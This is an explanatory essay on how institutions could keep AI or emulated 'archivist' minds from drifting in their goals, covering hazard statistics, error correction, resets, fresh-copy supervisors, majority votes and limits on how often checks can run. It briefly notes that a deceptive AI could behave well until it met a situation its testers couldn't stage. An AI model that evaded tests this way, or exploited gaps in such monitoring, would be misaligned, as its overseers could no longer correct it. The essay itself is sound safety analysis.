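Suppose thousands of libraries run archivists and record how many lose their goals each year. A falling rate wouldn't prove that archivists become more stable with age, because the rate would also fall if some were fragile from the start and lost their goals early.

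For example, suppose half the archivists have a constant 1 in 100 chance of losing their goals each year, and the other half have a constant 1 in 100,000 chance. In the first year, about 1 in 200 archivists lose their goals. After 500 years, the yearly rate among those that still have their goals is about 1 in 13,000, although no archivist has become more stable.

Researchers who study how AI agents fail at long tasks have met the same problem. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing, or hazard, for each minute that a human would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Later analyses seemed to show the hazard falling as a task goes on, and Ord withdrew the constant-hazard explanation. *Within-task hazards of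 AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success curves can't establish whether the hazard falls within a task, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same curve as a falling hazard.

Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. For archivists, this would mean starting two copies from the same saved state and giving each its own books and visitors. If each archivist's hazard is constant over time, even if it differs between archivists, two copies are as likely to both keep their goal for 500 years as one copy is to keep it for 1,000. In the example above, both chances are about 50%. If each archivist's hazard falls with age, the pair will do worse than the single copy, because both copies have to get through the early years, when the hazard is highest.

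At a speed-up factor of 10,000, the whole trial would take about five weeks. It would mislead the librarians if the two copies failed or survived together for a reason other than the copies' shared starting point, such as reading the same persuasive book.

Zhao applied the method to task records from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. In one release of the records, the results for five leading models counted against a falling average hazard, under assumptions that the data can't confirm. In a later release, the result depended on how the researchers had obtained the human times. These results concern failed tasks, not changed goals, but they show how easily an observer could mistake early failures among weak agents for growing stability in every agent.

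### What digital error correction can fix

Some changes to the archivist would be hardware faults, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the file that stores its goal. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction can make such faults extremely rare, even over billions of years.

The basic method is redundancy. The archivist keeps several copies of the file, compares them regularly, and repairs any copy that disagrees with the majority. Damage then lasts only if it hits most of the copies before the next comparison, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of copies.

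An online discussion of the report used a memory error rate of about 1.5 flips per 100 billion bits per day. Suppose the archivist has a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) and repairs it daily for a billion years. With three copies of every bit, about two million bits would still go wrong. With five copies, the chance of even one lasting error is about 1 in 10,000. Keeping five copies at each of five separate sites would also protect the data from earthquakes and accidental deletion, but would take 25 times the original storage.

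Error-correcting codes can protect data with less redundancy than plain copying. Under certain assumptions, the noisy-channel theorem implies that the chance of an error in a long enough message can be made arbitrarily small while the message grows by only a small constant factor. The theorem doesn't provide a way to construct these codes, but the best ones today come close to the theoretical limit.

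Errors could also occur while the archivist is thinking and pass from one operation to the next. To prevent this, a designer can split a computation into parts, run each part on several machines, and use the most common result as the input to the next part. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this approach in the 1950s. The error rate falls exponentially as machines are added, so the hardware needed per operation grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. If each extra machine made an error ten times less likely, the archivist could think for a thousand times as long at the same overall risk with three more machines.

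These methods rely on data in discrete units, which nearly all of today's AI systems use. They also assume that errors are largely independent, so keeping five copies on one computer doesn't help if a meteor destroys it.

Error correction can't protect the archivist from changes that come from correctly processing new information. Suppose reading a book adjusts the archivist's parameters so that it cares slightly more about tidy shelves. If five machines carry out the adjustment, all five get the same result, so the vote confirms it. Error correction then preserves the new parameters just as it preserved the old ones.

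### Resetting the archivist

*AGI and Lock-in* therefore asks how an institution run by AIs could keep its goals even if individual AIs sometimes drifted. It generally proposes giving less power to AIs that have acted and learned for a long time, and more to AIs that have changed little.

The simplest way to correct drift is a reset, which restores a digital mind to an earlier saved state. Suppose the librarians return the archivist to its tested first-day state at the end of every subjective year. If the chance of a goal change is a constant 1 in 1,000 per subjective year, they should still expect about one change every thousand years, but it will last less than a year instead of the rest of the millennium. If the archivist's values follow a random walk, they will typically move about one step from the original values before each reset.

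A reset does not prevent or undo the damage a changed archivist does in the meantime. There is still a 63% chance of at least one bad year in the thousand. If the archivist sells the rarest manuscripts in that year, replacing it with a faithful one will not bring them back.

Resets can make things worse if the hazard falls with age. With a hazard of 0.1/n² in year n, a yearly reset to the first day would make the archivist repeat its most dangerous year each time, and the librarians should expect its goal to change in about a hundred years out of a thousand. It would be better to save a copy after ten years and reset to that one, since the chance of a change in its next year is only about 0.08%. But they would have to test the copy carefully before saving it, because there is a 15% chance that its goal has already changed, and every later copy would inherit the change.

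Frequent resets also waste learning. If a new copy needs six months to get to know the collection before it can do useful work, the costs and benefits over a thousand subjective years might look like this:

| Time between resets | Years of useful work in 1,000 | Chance that a copy's goal has changed by its reset, with a constant hazard of 1 in 1,000 | Typical distance at the reset on a random walk |
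|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 500 | 0.1% | 1 step |
| 10 years | 950 | 1% | 3.2 steps |
| 100 years | 995 | 9.5% | 10 steps |
| No resets | 999.5 | 63% | 32 steps |

### Judges and supervisors

Some work needs more experience than frequent resets allow. For a novel or high-stakes decision, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting a fresh copy that still has the original values and telling it only what it needs to judge the case. Other fresh copies could advise on how to brief it. If an archivist wanted to pulp the newspapers after three hundred years, a copy from its first day could hear the arguments and decide. The copy could look for the signs of drift that *AGI and Lock-in* describes, such as a conclusion that an earlier version would reject.

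Listening to the arguments might corrupt the judge too. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a sealed "safe", intended for keeping secrets, that could limit the damage. Two short-lived copies enter the safe, speak freely, and send out a single bit of information, such as yes or no. An argument that corrupted a judge inside couldn't spread to anyone outside. But it could still produce the wrong answer, and an irreversible decision based on that answer couldn't be corrected.

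For long research projects, the report suggests that copies that have spent much less time on the subject approve every new insight or design. They might not be able to tell whether each was right, but they could stop anything catastrophic. Tools for reading an AI's internal activity might also let a supervisor detect a change in its goals without hearing the argument that caused it. We don't know how readable future systems will be, but an institution could choose its systems partly for readability.

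The report also considers what a supervisor should check. The supervisor could compare all of a system's values with the original ones, which is hard if the values are complex. Alternatively, the institution could put one central group in charge of interpreting its goals, and a supervisor would check only whether a system knew roughly what that group would say and was motivated to follow it. An archivist that came across a talking book could then ask the group whether the book counted as legible instead of deciding for itself. But a mistake by the central group would affect every archivist at once.

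### Tests and votes

Repeated testing could catch changes between resets. For instance, a few copies could read an influential new book before the rest of the archivists do, and testers could check whether it had altered the copies' goals. The testers might be affected too, but if even a few stayed unaffected and became suspicious, they could raise the alarm and have the readers and the other testers reset.

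Long periods of thought are especially hard to test. The most direct way to find out how an archivist behaves after a thousand subjective years is to run one for that long. An archivist that wanted to deceive its testers could also behave well until it met a situation they couldn't have produced for a test. The report suggests supervising systems whenever they face such a situation.

Several copies can also vote. If three independent copies each make the wrong decision 1% of the time, at least two of them will be wrong together only about 0.03% of the time:

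chance of a wrong majority = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If five copies of the agent each err 1% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them is wrong about 0.001% of the time. But if the errors come from a flaw in their shared saved state, the copies all err together, and the vote is wrong 1% of the time however many copies there are.

Real errors would probably be a mix of independent and shared ones. If each copy has a 0.9% chance of an independent error and there is a 0.1% chance of an error they all share, a majority vote of three copies will be wrong about 0.12% of the time. Adding more copies can bring this down to 0.1%, but no further. As *AGI and Lock-in* says, majority votes remove drift that is effectively random. A thousand archivists that all read the same slanted books would drift in the same direction, so a vote among them would not correct the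 drift.

### Long projects without a long-lived mind

Combining resets with votes allows a huge amount of thinking without any copy thinking for long. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves. A system that gets 1% of its moves wrong would be expected to fail after about a hundred.

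Meyerson and colleagues had a separate run of a language model make each move. It received only the information needed for that step, and returned a move and the new position. For every step they collected answers until one was ahead of all the others by a fixed number of votes, k. If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with it, then:

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

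If p is 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing the million moves without a mistake. A lead of four raises it to about 99%, so here too a little more redundancy supports a much longer computation. The researchers also discarded answers that looked unreliable in form, such as those in the wrong format, partly to reduce errors that several runs would share. The system completed the puzzle without an error, and relatively small models were good enough.

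This method works if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. In the Towers of Hanoi, there is a correct next move, and a short message can describe the whole position. It is less clear how to divide up a question like what "legible" ought to mean, or what would count as the right answer to it.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed a similar arrangement for brain emulations. An employer would save an emulation in its most productive state, then run a copy of that state for each short task and delete the copy afterward. Replacing copies after a short period of work would also prevent "ideological drift", Shulman's term for divergence in their values. The employer could test the saved state exhaustively, using staged situations and direct observation of the software, and every copy would start with the motives that had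 passed.

Shulman's scheme keeps some learning between resets. If a task needs background knowledge, one copy acquires it, and the employer saves a new snapshot from which later copies start. The archivist could spend six months learning the collection once, instead of after every reset. But any drift during those six months would become part of the snapshot.

The emulations would also have to accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Some might accept deletion because they regard the other copies as a continuation of themselves. Others might accept it as soldiers accept death for a cause, if other copies can carry on their commitments.

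Hanson also expects short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work in a world of emulations. A spur lasts at most a working day. It costs a half to a third as much as a copy that goes on living, but it gives up the chance to learn from the task. He typically imagines emulations running at 1,000 times human speed.

Hanson thinks an emulation would have to retire within a few subjective centuries, because brains become less flexible as they adapt to particular surroundings and it could no longer compete with younger emulations. At 1,000 times human speed, that is a few months of real time. If he is right, employers would have an economic reason not to let an emulation work for a thousand subjective years, whether or not its values were changing. An AI that isn't a copy of a brain might not age this way.

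In *Shulman On Superorgs*, an Overcoming Bias post replying to Shulman, Hanson argues that relying on short-lived copies of one mind could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks may have no easy way to merge what they have learned. If one copy of an archivist becomes an expert on parchment and another on water damage, the library may have to choose which to keep as the model for future copies. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also doubts that a large mind's values can easily be separated from the rest of it, so finding and removing differences in values might take a lot of resources.

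Competition makes these drawbacks matter more. Shulman warns that competitive pressure could force nearly everyone to adopt alterations that raise productivity but also increase the risk of insanity or changed values. A library that reset and supervised its archivists would spend time and resources on precautions that a rival could skip.

A relay of short-lived archivists would avoid some of the loss by passing on notes. A thousand years of thinking could be split among a thousand archivists, each starting from the same saved state, reading the conclusions of those before it, and working for a year. But experiments in which models took over another model's history suggest that the notes could carry drift as well as knowledge. If one archivist wrote that scans were as good as paper, the next might start from that assumption and take it a little further.

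Resets and supervision would also remove changes that people might want. An archivist might realize that its first reading of "legible" had ignored blind readers, and a reset would delete that insight unless someone had recorded it. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its methods would suppress changes that come from reflection as well as accidental ones. It adds that some of these methods, including frequent resets, would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AIs might also deserve moral consideration.

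Nevertheless, according to the report, an institution could more likely than not practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to remove. This estimate assumes that people have already built AIs with the intended goals and can spend the time and resources needed to check them.

### What speed adds

All four models measure time in subjective years, so running the archivist faster doesn't change the chance that its goal survives a thousand subjective years. But speed matters because people outside check on the archivist in clock time. If it ran 10,000 times faster, a librarian's daily visits would be 27 subjective years apart.

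| Speed-up factor | Subjective years between daily checks | Chance that the goal changes between checks, with a constant hazard of 1 in 1,000 | Typical distance between checks on a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 1.7 steps |
| 10,000 | 27 | 2.7% | 5.2 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 | 94% | 52 steps |

If the archivist wrote one page of notes per subjective day, the librarian would also have 10,000 new pages to read each morning.

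Saved copies would make it easier to find when something had gone wrong. Hanson estimates that emulations could feasibly archive themselves at least every five subjective minutes. An archivist running at 10,000 times human speed would produce 2.88 million such copies between daily visits. If the librarian found that its goal had changed, she could test the middle copy, discard the half of the record that couldn't contain the change, and repeat. She would need about 22 tests to find the five subjective minutes in which it happened, provided that the test was reliable and the change had been permanent. She could then restore the last good copy.

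The archivist could instead pause for a check after every subjective year. At a speed-up of 10,000, that year takes 53 minutes. If the check takes an hour and librarians work in shifts around the clock, the overall speed-up falls to about 4,700. With hour-long checks, even a much faster archivist couldn't exceed an overall speed-up of about 8,800, the number of hours in a year, because it would spend nearly all its time waiting.

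To go faster than that, the librarians would have to leave most of the checking to other fast minds. Supervisors running at the archivist's speed could check it every subjective day, and each could work for a subjective month before a fresh copy replaced it. About 330 supervisors would serve between one of the librarians' daily visits and the next. The librarians couldn't examine them all, but every supervisor would start from the same saved state, which the librarians could have spent months testing before they switched the archivist on. Any flaw they missed would appear in all 330.
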